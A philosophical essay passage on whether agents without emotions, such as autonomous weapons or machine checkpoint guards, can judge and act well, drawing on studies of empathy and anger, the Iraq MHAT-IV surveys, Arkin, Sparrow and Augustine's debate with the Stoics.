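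Smith seems to fall short in two ways. He came to do his duty, which merely happened to concern you, and he isn't fond of you. An emotionless visitor could avoid the first fault by coming for your sake, because you are lonely and he aims to make you less so. You might still wish he had missed you, because being fond of someone is part of being their friend.

Stocker's example is good evidence that an agent without emotions would make a poor friend, and perhaps a poor nurse, but it doesn't show that such an agent would treat strangers worse than it should. The driver at the checkpoint is a stranger to the guard. He needs the guard to hold fire because a shot would kill him and his children, but he doesn't need the guard to like him.

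### The reasons of the people in charge

Perhaps a weapon doesn't need reasons of its own if the people who deploy it have good ones. An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heart and shocks it automatically when needed. The device has no reasons for acting, but nobody thinks this wrongs the patient, because the cardiologist had good reasons for implanting it. A commander who wants to protect both the town and its drivers could make the same argument for a machine guard.

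Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, reaches a similar position through a dilemma. If an autonomous weapon is a genuine moral agent, it can act for reasons and take responsibility for what it does. It may then have rights, and making it fight for us could be a serious wrong. If it isn't an agent, its behaviour results from decisions people made earlier, and we should judge those people. He says it makes no moral difference whether a set of procedures is carried out by software or by an office full of workers.

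Skerker and colleagues reply that the commander can't pass on his permission to kill. In their view, soldiers implicitly give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers, who do the same in return. They give it up only to agents who can understand the value of a life, so a soldier killed by a robot has been wronged even if he was a legitimate target. The paper compares the commander to an accountant who may look at a client's financial records but may not send them to another firm.

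The comparison assumes the machine is like another firm. If it is only a tool, it is more like the accountant's software, which the client has no reason to resent. A soldier who wanted to survive might also prefer to face a machine that never failed to recognise a surrender, so it is hard to know what soldiers would agree to. Skerker and colleagues aim mainly to explain why many people find killing by robots grotesque, and they don't expect to persuade sceptics. One of them admits he doesn't find being killed by a robot worse than being killed by a terrorist.

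The appeal to the commander's reasons has a more practical limit. A commander can have good reasons for his general instructions but may know nothing about a particular car that the machine later fires at. The more the machine has to work out for itself, the less his reasons explain why it fired at that car. If his reasons are bad, a machine that relies entirely on them has no better reasons to act on.

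### Agent-regret

Some of what emotion does comes after the decision. Skerker and colleagues expect a soldier who has killed to need a quiet moment, or to talk about it later with what Bernard Williams called agent-regret, the regret people feel about harm they caused even if they weren't at fault. Williams's example was a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Everyone who sees the accident will be sorry, but the driver will feel something more, and will want to make up for it if he can. His friends will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think there was something odd about him if he agreed at once and drove on.

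Remorse is the pain of having done wrong, and it usually comes with a wish to undo the wrong or make amends. It leads people to apologise and repair the damage, and it can change what they do next time. Remorse matters both because it is useful for future judgment and because of what it expresses to the people who were harmed.

Suppose the guard shoots and then learns that the driver's brakes had failed. A human guard who feels remorse may lie awake going over the decision, and look harder at the next car. A machine can compare its estimate of the danger with what actually happened, identify the evidence that misled it, and adjust. This can improve later decisions much as remorse does, and may work better, because a remorseful guard may hesitate too long when a real bomber comes. A machine can adjust without overreacting to a single mistake, and its makers can pass the correction on to every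 other machine of the same kind. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, has modelled guilt in software by restricting a robot's weapons after it causes harm, though the restriction need not cause the robot any distress.

A machine can correct its errors only if it has a standard for what counts as an error. If the army sets that standard, the machine will repeat whatever the army excuses. A soldier who killed a family at a checkpoint may still feel that he did something terrible after an inquiry clears him, and refuse to serve at another checkpoint. His remorse gives him a standard that his superiors don't control. A machine could have something similar if it counted the family's deaths as a loss whatever the inquiry decided, but its designers would have to want a machine whose judgments differed from their own.

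Agent-regret is harder to replace with error correction, because there may be no error. In the earlier calculation, if the chance of an attack really was 0.5 and every life counted equally, firing was the better choice, even though the car would be harmless half the time. A guard who fired at a harmless car would have no mistake to correct, and adjusting his estimate because of that one car could make him worse at judging the next. But a family would be dead, and their relatives would be owed at least an explanation and probably help. An emotionless agent could recognise this if it treated causing harm, and not only making mistakes, as creating duties. It could report the deaths, get medical help for the survivors and arrange compensation. But it couldn't grieve, as Augustine thought a wise man would over the wars he was right to fight.

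### What the bereaved are owed

If a machine shoots and kills the driver of a harmless car, the driver's brother may want it to be sorry, as well as wanting a full report and a payment. A person who apologizes to him usually conveys that they now see the worth of those they hurt and are pained by what they did. A machine could truthfully tell him that it fired, that the car was harmless, and what its makers have changed, but it would mislead him if it said it was heartbroken.

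Burri and Arandjelović disagree about how much this matters. Burri, as Arandjelović quotes her, says that holding wrongdoers accountable isn't limited to making them suffer. Arandjelović answers that apology and remorse also depend on the wrongdoer's being able to feel, and that victims have a real need for retribution. He is right that an apology without feeling lacks something people value. But it doesn't follow that the verdict that led to the shot was any worse, and shooting fewer families would reduce the need for apologies. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* adds that since military robots will certainly make mistakes, they should at least be able to interpret human blame and respond to it properly. A machine might do this by stopping, accepting correction and explaining itself, though this would not comfort the brother much.

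The commander could apologise in the machine's place, as the American military expressed regret for the deaths near Tal Afar, but he might not feel much remorse. Williams's driver suffers as he does because he was driving, and the owner of the haulage company probably suffers less. Robillard worries that if people see a weapon's actions as separate from human decisions, its designers and commanders will feel no need to ask whether they were at fault. An army could then kill a family at a checkpoint without anyone feeling that he had done it. To prevent this, the army could name an officer in advance who must answer for each machine's shots, and send him to meet the relatives.

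## How emotions lead judgment astray

An officer who meets the relatives of someone a soldier has shot may have to admit that the soldier fired because he was terrified, or because a bomb had killed his friend the day before. Remorse may make the soldier more careful in future, but without the fear or anger he might not have fired at all. If emotions spoil more decisions than they improve, an agent without them has an advantage.

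Almost nobody defends panic or rage at a checkpoint. But psychologists have found some evidence that gentler emotions also impair judgment, which would make the case against emotion more serious.

### Moving one child up the list

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested whether feeling for one person can make people unfair to others. They played 60 students an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a terminal illness, whom the researchers had invented. A charity could give her an expensive drug to make her remaining time more comfortable, but she was on a waiting list behind children who needed it more urgently or had waited longer. The researchers asked half the students to listen objectively and the other half to imagine how Sheri felt. Each student could then move her into the group that would get help at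 once, knowing that this would make other children wait longer. Of the students who imagined her feelings, 73 per cent moved her, compared with 33 per cent of those who listened objectively.

In the other experiment, students assigned one person to a pleasant task and another to an unpleasant one. The researchers led some students to feel empathy for one of the two people, and these students were more likely to give that person the pleasant task. The other students mostly chose fairly. But the students who showed favouritism agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral. Empathy had changed their choices, apparently without affecting their moral judgment. They failed to act on that judgment, which an agent could also do even if its judgment was sound.

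Empathy can also affect the verdict. *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* reports a small experiment in which 27 participants rated a 90–10 split of money as fairer, and felt less outraged by it, when they felt empathy for the person responsible. By contrast, Urbanska and colleagues (2019) found that people who empathised with the victim of an unequal division saw it as more unfair, partly because they became angry on the victim's behalf. Neither result shows that empathy made anyone's judgment worse. Someone who feels for the person with 10 per cent may see an injustice that a detached observer would dismiss.

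These effects also depend on how researchers produce the empathy. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people gave over 70 per cent of their money to someone they had seen suffering, when they would otherwise have tended towards an equal split. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that asking people to imagine someone else's perspective, a common exercise, did not change how much they gave. Watching someone suffer may have a stronger effect than being asked to imagine it.

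### Bloom's case for compassion

The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks results like Batson's show a general fault in empathy. In *Against Empathy* (Carnegie Council, 2016), a talk about his book, he argues that affective empathy makes people worse at deciding what to do. He does not object to cognitive empathy, which he regards as a kind of intelligence.

Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight. It makes people care about whoever it falls on, but they tend to point it at people who are attractive, nearby or similar to themselves. He describes a brain-imaging study in which male football fans watched another man receive shocks. Their brains responded much as they did to their own pain when they believed the man supported their team, but if they believed he supported a rival, this response fell and regions associated with pleasure became more active.

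Empathy also can't take in large numbers. When the American teenager Natalee Holloway disappeared in Aruba in 2005, US television networks gave her 18 times as much coverage as the killing in Darfur, where at least tens of thousands of people were dying. Bloom also imagines a vaccine that kills one girl but saves many other children. The public may demand an end to the vaccination programme because it can feel for her parents but not for those whose children would have died without it.

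Empathy with victims can lead to violence against whoever people blame. Bloom and his colleagues gave participants an invented story in which attackers in Egypt or Kenya kidnapped, tortured and killed journalists, and asked how the United States should respond. The more empathetic participants favoured more aggressive responses. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with Cutright's warning about the desire for revenge among soldiers.

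Bloom recommends compassion instead of empathy. When his uncle had cancer, the doctors his uncle liked best were calm and honest with him and didn't share his anxiety. Compassion can also extend to people nobody can picture, such as those who will live with climate change a century from now. Bloom agrees with Hume that people need something to move them to act, but he doesn't think it has to be feeling the pain of others. An agent that felt no compassion would lack something he values, unless its goals could motivate it in the same way.

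Bloom uses Batson's experiment as evidence against empathy, but it may count just as much against compassion. By "empathy" Batson mainly means what he calls empathic concern. His essay for the National Humanities Center, *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), lists sympathy, compassion and tenderness as examples, and the subtitle of the 1995 paper is "When Compassion and Justice Conflict". The students who moved Sheri up the list may have felt sorry for her without feeling anything like her pain.

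Compassion can also override honesty. Lupoli and colleagues (2017) had people give feedback on a badly written essay, and those who felt compassion for the writer were more likely to tell a kind lie about it. Bloom could answer that he recommends *rational* compassion, which reasoning keeps in check. But if reasoning prevents the favouritism, he needs to explain why it couldn't keep empathy in check too.

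*Feeling No Pain*, a review in The American Scholar, makes a related objection to Bloom's account of the many donations sent to Newtown, Connecticut, after a gunman killed children at a school there. According to the review, Bloom assumes that empathy produced these donations because he finds them excessive, and he tends to credit compassion with whatever he finds reasonable. If he sorts cases this way, compassion will always look better than empathy. The review accepts that empathy can mislead people, but that doesn't show that they would be better off without it.

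The evidence for one of Bloom's main claims has also weakened since his talk. He said that people care more about one person than about eight if they focus on the one as an individual, and Decety (2021) lists the pull of an identifiable victim as a reason to distrust empathy as a moral guide. In an influential 2005 experiment, people offered more help to a single identified child than to an unidentified one, and the researchers attributed this to emotion. Gilad Feldman and his colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans and found no such difference. People may still neglect large numbers, but identifying one victim doesn't reliably make them give more.

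Defenders of empathy can also propose spreading it more widely instead of getting rid of it. In *Balancing Emotional Scales* (2025), Kahhale, Hackel and Zaki studied what happened when US states began letting crime victims tell courts how they had suffered. In 918,152 prison records from 21 states, the change had no significant effect on sentences for robbery, rape or assault, though critics of such statements would have expected harsher ones. The researchers suspected that people feel for victims anyway, so a statement adds little.

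Kahhale and colleagues asked 183 people recruited online to sentence a man who had broken into a car and assaulted its owner. Those who read only the police report gave him 4.2 years on average. Those who also read the victim's account and the offender's expression of remorse gave him 3.2 years. People who read both men's statements felt for both, and were less inclined to dehumanize the offender. The researchers conclude that courts may do better to hear more perspectives than to exclude emotion.

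Nobody knows the right sentence for an imaginary burglar, so the experiment can't show that the more lenient sentence was fairer. The prison records also don't identify which courts heard from a victim. But the results undermine the assumption that a juror who hears no emotional testimony starts neutral. Similarly, a checkpoint guard who has heard nothing about a driver may already feel a great deal for the other guards.

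The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends empathy and anger in *Empathy, Anger, and the Richness of Life* (2017), arguing that a wide emotional range is valuable in itself. He may be right, but an emotion can enrich a person's life and still make them a worse judge. Bloom himself says that empathy is one of the pleasures of fiction, sport and raising children.

### Anger and misconduct in Iraq

The best-known evidence on emotion and conduct in war comes from the US Army's fourth mental health survey of troops in Iraq, usually called MHAT-IV. In 2006, researchers questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines, and for the first time asked about ethics. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, only 47 per cent of the soldiers and 38 per cent of the Marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. More than a third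 thought torture should be allowed to save the life of a fellow soldier or Marine. Fewer than half said they would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

About 10 per cent of those surveyed admitted mistreating noncombatants or damaging property unnecessarily. In a later table from the same survey, 13 per cent of soldiers reported damaging property unnecessarily and 6 per cent reported hitting or kicking a noncombatant without need, so the exact rates are uncertain.

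In MHAT-IV, troops who had high levels of anger, had seen a lot of combat or had symptoms of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those who did not, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*. People who cite the finding often mention only anger, but the three often go together. A soldier whose patrol comes under fire every week will probably be angrier than one who spends his tour repairing trucks, and he will also meet far more civilians whom he could mistreat.

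Wilk and colleagues (2013) later tried to separate these factors in *Unethical Battlefield Conduct Reported by Soldiers Serving in the Iraq War*. They compared how strongly each was associated with misconduct after accounting for the others, on a scale where 0 means no association. The figure was 0.30 for aggression, 0.14 for witnessing atrocities, 0.13 for fighting and only 0.04 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

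This is weaker evidence against anger than it seems, because people can behave aggressively without being angry. Kicking a civilian is itself aggressive, so it isn't surprising that soldiers who report a lot of aggression also report more such acts. The weak result for PTSD counts against the idea that emotional disturbance of any kind leads to abuse, since people with PTSD often suffer intense fear and distress.

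The Army also tried to improve soldiers' conduct. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a programme that one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers went through in the winter of 2007–08. Starting with officers, leaders at each level trained those directly below them until the programme reached everyone. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups watched and discussed scenes from war films. One scene, from *Platoon*, shows soldiers attacking villagers in a rage. Another, from *Black Hawk Down*, concerns whether a child is an enemy fighter.

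The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the training and 421 soldiers from the same brigade about three months after it. The share of soldiers who had needlessly damaged property fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share who would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The amount of combat a soldier had seen was the strongest predictor of misconduct, and PTSD did not predict misconduct once the researchers controlled for combat exposure.

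The training may well have helped, but the study can't show how much. It had no untrained brigade for comparison, and violence in Iraq was falling at the time. If combat leads to misconduct, less combat would have reduced misconduct even without the training.

All these studies also rely on soldiers' accounts of themselves. The surveys were anonymous, which should have encouraged honesty, but soldiers whose commanders had just told them what good conduct was knew which answers looked bad. A soldier who thinks he was right to kick in a door won't count it as needless damage. The questions about soldiers' own conduct also covered insults, kicks and broken property, but not wrongful killings. So the surveys provide some evidence that anger is associated with petty abuse, but very little about what makes a guard fire at a family.

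### Robots without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, who modelled guilt in software, used the MHAT-IV findings in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) to argue for building robot soldiers. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, and training has never fully prevented it.
2. They do so partly because of fear, anger and the desire for revenge, and partly because stress makes them misread what they see.
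3. Engineers can build a robot that has none of these emotions and doesn't need to protect itself.
4. Therefore, robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, even if they never obey them perfectly.

Arkin adds that robots will have better sensors and will combine information from many sources faster than people can. He supports leaving emotions out by quoting Walzer's remark in *Just and Unjust Wars* that fear and hysteria are always latent in combat.

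In 1988, under the stress of a battle with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was diving towards them, although the ship's computer had recorded it climbing. They seem to have expected an attack and interpreted what they saw to match. Fear probably made this worse, but people also misread evidence to suit their expectations when they are calm, so removing fear might not have saved the airliner.

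The third step combines two separate advantages. A robot can let a suspicious car come closer both because it isn't afraid and because no soldier dies if the car blows it up. A remote-controlled gun would have the second advantage even if its operator, in another town, had every human emotion. Remote-controlled weapons could therefore save some of the lives that Arkin expects robots to save.

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, defends autonomous weapons in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He argues that critics judge these weapons against an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, thinks rationally, controls his negative emotions and does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that no one is like this, especially in combat.

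Heller makes three replies to the claim that weapons need compassion: the laws of war don't require soldiers to feel it, stress and anger do far more harm in combat than compassion does good, and compassion itself sometimes leads soldiers to act badly. The first reply seems right about what the law demands, though compassion might still make a soldier more likely to obey it. The second is hard to check because nobody has counted the civilians whom compassion saved. When a soldier holds fire out of pity, there is usually no incident to report, while an angry soldier who shoots may leave bodies and prompt an inquiry. Heller could still be right, but the available records would show more harm from anger than good from compassion even if he were wrong.

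He is also confident that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have. He risks making the mistake he finds in his opponents, because he is comparing real soldiers with the machines he expects to see. A fair test would compare real soldiers with a real machine in the same streets, against an enemy trying to fool both.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that machines would do well in such a test. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he points out that a weapon that targets armed men would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, from any angle and in poor light. Machines have become much better at this since he wrote. His other examples are harder because they depend on what people are doing and why. In some places, men who have no part in the fighting carry guns as a matter of honour. An old tank may be in a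 playground for children to climb on. An enemy may be trying to surrender, and an attack on a legitimate target can still be wrong if it would kill too many bystanders for what it achieves.

These objections concern what a machine can perceive and understand, and none includes the claim that it would do better if it were afraid or sorry. Sparrow also accepts that robots might be able to discriminate well enough in restricted settings with few civilians, such as submarine warfare.

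Sparrow has a different objection to Arkin's view that using robots would be ethical if they made fewer wrongful attacks than soldiers. He replies that Arkin is assuming that only the consequences matter. A soldier who shoots one prisoner can't excuse himself by pointing out that the rest of his unit would have shot two. Arkin can answer that a commander's position is different because he chooses whom to send rather than shooting prisoners himself, and that if he knows one force will kill fewer civilians than another, he needs a strong reason to send the other.

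Sparrow thinks there may be such a reason. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argues that even in war, people owe their enemies a kind of respect that requires relating to them as people, and that a robot can't do this. He admits that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is only a commander's weapon, like a rifle, whether using it shows disrespect depends largely on convention, as with the treatment of corpses. He still thinks this is enough to justify a ban. But respect of this kind doesn't obviously require emotion, since a sniper who feels nothing can recognise that he is aiming at a person.

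### Where the evidence for distortion is weak

If emotion generally distorts moral judgment, giving people an irrelevant emotion should easily make their judgments worse. Psychologists have tested this many times with disgust. Typically, they expose some participants to a foul smell, a dirty desk or a revolting film clip, then ask everyone how wrong it is to do something like keep the money from a lost wallet. The disgust has nothing to do with the wallet, so if it made participants judge more harshly, it would clearly be distorting their judgment.

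In a 2011 study of only 57 people, Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, whose theory makes disgust a building block of moral judgment, reported that people who had drunk something bitter condemned wrongdoing more harshly than those who had drunk water or something sweet. Ghelfi and colleagues reported in 2020 that the bitter drink had no clear effect when eleven laboratories repeated the experiment with more than 1,100 people.

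Landy and Goodwin found an average effect of *d* = 0.11, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, across 50 such experiments, before correcting for unpublished null results. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen disgusted person would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if disgust had no effect.

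This is awkward both for Prinz, whose theory requires emotions to shape moral verdicts, and for people who think emotions corrupt them. But fear and anger could still distort judgment. The disgust caused by a bad smell in a laboratory is mild, and people can usually tell that it comes from the bin and not from the man who kept the wallet. A frightened guard may be unable to tell how much of his fear comes from the approaching car and how much from last week's bomb.

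Anger has distorted judgment more in experiments of this sort. Baumann and DeSteno (2010), in *Emotion Guided Threat Detection*, had people recall an emotional memory and then decide very quickly whether a man in a photograph was holding a gun or something harmless, such as a wallet. People who had recalled something that made them angry were more likely to mistake the harmless object for a gun. Sadness and happiness didn't have this effect. So an emotion unrelated to the person being judged can make him look dangerous, but the effect seems to depend on the emotion.

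### Emotion as such, or the wrong emotion

One explanation for the damage emotions do is that emotion itself distorts judgment, so the less of it the better. Another is that the people who judged badly had emotions that were directed at the wrong target, or were too strong or too weak. The angry participants in the gun experiment fit the second explanation well, because the man in the photograph had done nothing to anger them.

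The second diagnosis depends on the idea of a fitting emotion. In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson distinguish an emotion's shape from its size. Envy has the wrong shape if your neighbour has nothing worth wanting. It has the wrong size if his lawnmower is only slightly better than yours and you envy him intensely. They also insist that whether an emotion is fitting is separate from whether it is good to feel it. If a cruel joke at a funeral is funny, amusement fits it, but it would still be wrong to laugh.

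A guard's fear of a car that keeps coming after warning shots can be fitting, because the car may well carry a bomb. His fear is too strong if he feels certain he is about to die when the chance, on the evidence, is one in ten. His anger at the driver fits only if the driver has done something wrong, and failing to see a checkpoint in the dark isn't wrong. On this diagnosis, the guard needs better emotions. MHAT-IV doesn't show whether that is true of soldiers in Iraq, because it recorded how angry they were but not whether they were angry at, for example, the men who planted a bomb or everyone who lived on the street.

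Sheri's case is harder to explain for people who blame only unfitting emotions. A dying child deserves pity, and nothing suggests that the students felt more of it than she deserved. They went wrong because they felt nothing comparable for the children above her on the list, so their emotions as a whole seem to have been out of proportion. Someone can perhaps feel for two men in a courtroom, as in the sentencing experiment, but nobody can feel separately for four hundred children on a waiting list, so people need a rule about whose turn it is. This limit on how much people can feel may be a fault in emotion as such.

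The two diagnoses predict different results, so experiments could help decide between them. Suppose researchers put soldiers in a checkpoint simulator where some cars carry bombs and the clues are good but not perfect. One group is calm, another is afraid only when a car shows real signs of danger, and a third is afraid because of something irrelevant, such as a film of an explosion watched beforehand. If emotion as such distorts judgment, both frightened groups should do worse than the calm one. If only unfitting emotion distorts it, the soldiers whose fear follows the evidence should do at least as well as the calm ones, and perhaps better, because fear would keep their attention on the relevant signs.

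The researchers would need to count both kinds of mistake, shooting innocent drivers and failing to shoot bombers. Suppose calm soldiers fire at 80 per cent of the bombers and 10 per cent of the innocent drivers. If frightened soldiers fire at 95 per cent of the bombers and 32 per cent of the innocent drivers, they are about as good at telling the two apart, by the standard measure, but more willing to shoot. If they fire at 80 per cent of the bombers and 32 per cent of the innocent drivers, fear has made them worse at telling the two apart. Being more willing to shoot might even be right on a night when most of the cars carry bombs, but being worse at telling bombers from innocent drivers benefits nobody.

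The researchers would also have to decide in advance, from the clues alone, which fears were fitting. If they called a fear unfitting whenever it led to a mistake, no mistake could count against the second diagnosis, just as Bloom's compassion can never fail if he credits it with every reasonable act. Even a well-run experiment would show only whether soldiers do better with less fear or with fear that follows the evidence. The calm soldiers would still care whether they and the driver lived, so their scores would not show how a guard that had never felt anything would do.

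## Augustine on right and wrong emotions

Augustine (354–430), the bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa, thought that whether an emotion is right or wrong depends on what the person loves. In *City of God*, he defends fear, anger and grief against the Stoics, who thought a wise person would be free of all three. He discusses emotion in the ninth and fourteenth books, which he wrote between about 415 and 420.

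### The Stoic ideal

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoicism* describes the Stoic view that emotions such as fear and envy are, or come from, false judgments. This view rests on the belief that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil. For the Stoics, health, money and even life are worth choosing when one can have them, but a person can be happy without them. In the podcast interview *Sarah Byers on Augustine's Ethics*, Adamson and Byers discuss someone who slips on the ice, breaks her hip and grieves. On the Stoic view, she wrongly judges both that something bad has happened to her and that she is right to be cast down by it.

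The Stoics wanted to eliminate passions, not just moderate them, because they regarded passions as false beliefs, and there is no reason to hold a false belief even in moderation. Plato and Aristotle thought the soul had an irrational part that reason could restrain or train. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stoic Philosophy of Mind* explains that the Stoics recognised no such part.

The Stoics called freedom from the passions *apatheia*. The English word "apathy" comes from it, but they didn't imagine a wise man who was indifferent to everything. As Augustine reports, they allowed him three good feelings, each of which replaced an ordinary passion:

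| What the feeling is about | Passion | Good feeling in the wise |
|---|---|---|
| Something good in the future | Desire | Will |
| Something good in the present | Joy | Contentment |
| Something bad in the future | Fear | Caution |
| Something bad in the present | Sorrow | None |

Sorrow has no counterpart because the Stoics thought that vice is the only real evil and that a wise man has none, so nothing bad can happen to him.

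The Stoics classed pity as a kind of sorrow, so the wise man had to do without it too. Seneca, in *Of Clemency*, calls it a fault of weak minds that can't bear to see suffering. He complains that people who feel pity look at a man's misfortunes without asking whether he caused them, so some would free the worst criminals from prison because they cried. He recommends mercy instead, which he says is combined with reason. Sorabji (2000), in *Christians on Moderation versus Eradication*, quotes similar advice from Epictetus, a later Stoic, about meeting a man who is weeping because his child has gone away. Epictetus says you may go along with him, and even groan with him if necessary, but should take care not to groan inside.

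The Stoics thought that a good person could comfort and spare others without feeling sorry for them. Mercy, as Seneca described it, is an early example of a functional substitute for compassion.

### The philosopher in the storm

Augustine's main evidence against the Stoics is a story from the Roman writer Aulus Gellius, who once sailed with an eminent Stoic philosopher. When a violent storm came up, the philosopher turned pale. The other passengers, though in danger themselves, were curious to see whether a philosopher would be as frightened as anyone else. After the storm, a rich man teased him about turning pale and said that he himself had stayed calm. The philosopher borrowed a reply from the earlier thinker Aristippus, to the effect that a worthless man has less to lose.

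Gellius asked for a more serious explanation, and the philosopher took a book by Epictetus out of his bag. Augustine summarises what Gellius read there roughly as follows:

1. Something alarming makes an impression on the mind, and nobody can control whether or when this happens.
2. Even a wise man may tremble or turn pale for a moment, before he has had time to reason.
3. He can then accept or reject the impression that he is facing something bad.
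4. A fool accepts it. A wise man rejects it and keeps his settled view of what he ought to seek and avoid.

Seneca had drawn the same distinction. In *Of Anger*, he compares involuntary reactions to shivering when cold water hits you or feeling dizzy at the edge of a cliff. He says that reasoning cannot prevent these reactions but can prevent anger, because anger is voluntary.

Augustine concluded that the Stoics and the followers of Aristotle disagreed only about words. The Aristotelians said that a wise man has passions and controls them, while the Stoics said that he has none. But a Stoic philosopher had gone pale when his life was in danger, and Augustine argued that he wouldn't have done so if he had thought his life was worth nothing. The Stoics called life an "advantage" and the Aristotelians called it a good, but both were alarmed at the thought of losing it, and both said they would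 rather die than do wrong.

In *First Movements in Augustine*, Sorabji thinks that this conclusion rests on a misreading, which he traces partly to a small change of spelling. Gellius, paraphrasing Epictetus, writes that the wise man's mind may grow pale (*pallescere*), but in his own comment on the passage he writes *pavescere*, which can mean either to tremble or to be afraid. Augustine then added the Latin word for fear and called the reaction a passion. The Stoics had denied that it was one, and they had a practical reason: Seneca wanted a man whose heart is pounding to be able to tell himself that he has not yet given in to fear. Sorabji believes the confusion also contributed to Augustine's condemnation of lust. Augustine treated involuntary sexual arousal as a sign that lust disobeys the will, but he never compared it with the flashing eyes that come before anger, which are just as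 involuntary.

Byers (2013), in *Preliminary Passions*, replies that Augustine understood the distinction. She points out that Seneca also used a form of *pavescere* for reactions that were not emotions, and that Augustine had read Seneca and Cicero and so didn't depend on Gellius. When Augustine discusses the biblical verse in which a great fear falls on Abraham, he reports that the Stoics counted a reaction as a passion only if reason gave in to it. Byers counts 32 descriptions of such reactions in Augustine's sermons. One example is the apostle Peter, who walks across the water towards Jesus, becomes afraid of the wind and begins to sink. Byers thinks Peter represents someone who has begun to doubt what really matters but has not yet accepted the wrong answer.

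Byers seems to be right that Augustine knew the difference, since even his summary in *City of God* includes the wise man's refusal to agree. Sorabji accepts that Augustine recorded the Stoic definition correctly when discussing Abraham. But Augustine could understand the distinction and still be wrong to think it unimportant. When a friend dies, an Aristotelian will say that something bad has happened and that a wise man will grieve in moderation, while a Stoic will say that nothing bad has happened, so there is nothing to grieve over. Augustine later argues at length that good people should feel sorrow, which would be unnecessary if the Stoics already agreed with him.

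Gao (2019), in *Rethinking Augustine's misunderstanding of the Stoic therapy of passions*, argues that Augustine deliberately departed from the philosophers because he had adopted a theological standard for judging emotions. This explanation fits the later chapters better than Augustine's own claim about words does. It also means that the example of the pale philosopher doesn't refute the Stoics, and that Augustine needs another argument against mercy without pity.

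### Asking why someone is angry

Augustine starts from the same story and says it would have been far more honourable if the Stoic had been disturbed by compassion for a fellow creature rather than by fear of shipwreck. He says that Christians care less about whether a devout person is angry, sad or afraid than about why. He thinks no sensible person would criticise someone for being angry with a wrongdoer and wanting to reform him, being sad about another's suffering and wanting to relieve it, or being afraid that a person in danger will die.

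These emotions have aims as well as objects, so Augustine's test is stricter than asking whether an emotion is fitting. If a driver swerves at a guard on purpose, the guard's anger is fitting, but Augustine would also ask what the guard wants. His anger may be good if he wants the driver to stop and never do it again, but it is bad if he wants to see the driver bleed, even though the driver deserves some anger.

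Augustine defines compassion as a fellow-feeling for another's misery that prompts us to help if we can. The definition combines affective empathy with the wish to help. He says compassion obeys reason when we show it without violating what is right, as when we give to the poor or forgive someone who repents. The students who moved Sheri Summers ahead of children with a better claim did not meet this condition, though Augustine would not have blamed them for pitying her.

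Seneca could answer that his wise man also gives to the poor, but without the misery. Augustine had once thought much the same. In an early work that Gao quotes, he wrote that someone who helps calmly, out of kindness and without feeling pain, still deserves to be called compassionate. Sorabji notes that when Augustine reviewed his own writings late in life, he denied that any such wise people exist. This is an objection to expecting calm kindness from human beings, but it gives no reason to think such kindness would be worse if somebody managed it.

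In *What Does the Happy Life Require?*, Cohoe connects the change to Augustine's views about happiness. As a recent convert, Augustine believed that people could be completely happy in this life, and that complete happiness had to be calm and secure against loss. He wrote then that a just person would not be made sorrowful by anyone's death. Once he decided that complete happiness had to wait for the next life, he no longer had to rule out grief in this one. Cohoe is answering the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who argues that Augustine's hope of heaven left him treating suffering on earth as unimportant. The order of Augustine's writings supports Cohoe here, because the colder passages come from the years when Augustine still hoped to be happy on earth.

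### What a person loves

Augustine gives the theory behind the test in the fourteenth book, where he says that emotions are nothing other than acts of will. In desire and joy the will consents to something, and in fear and sadness it turns away from something. He then explains the will in terms of love. People who love something desire it while they lack it, enjoy it once they have it, fear whatever threatens it, and are sad when the threat comes true. Augustine says that all these emotions are good if the love is good and bad if the love is bad.

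Suppose two guards are equally afraid of the same car. One cares only about getting home alive, while the other is thinking of the crowded market behind him and the children who may be in the car. Augustine would judge their fears differently because the guards love different things.

Augustine's standard is rightly ordered love, which means loving good things and loving each to the right degree. In the podcast interview, Byers says that on this view the woman with the broken hip may be sad, because health really is good for her, but she should be much sadder if she has told a lie.

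This standard doesn't cover everything that can go wrong with an emotion. A guard may love strangers as much as he should and still be convinced, on poor evidence, that a car contains a bomb. Augustine says that good emotions follow right reason, so he would presumably expect the guard to look at the evidence, but he is mainly concerned with people who want the wrong things.

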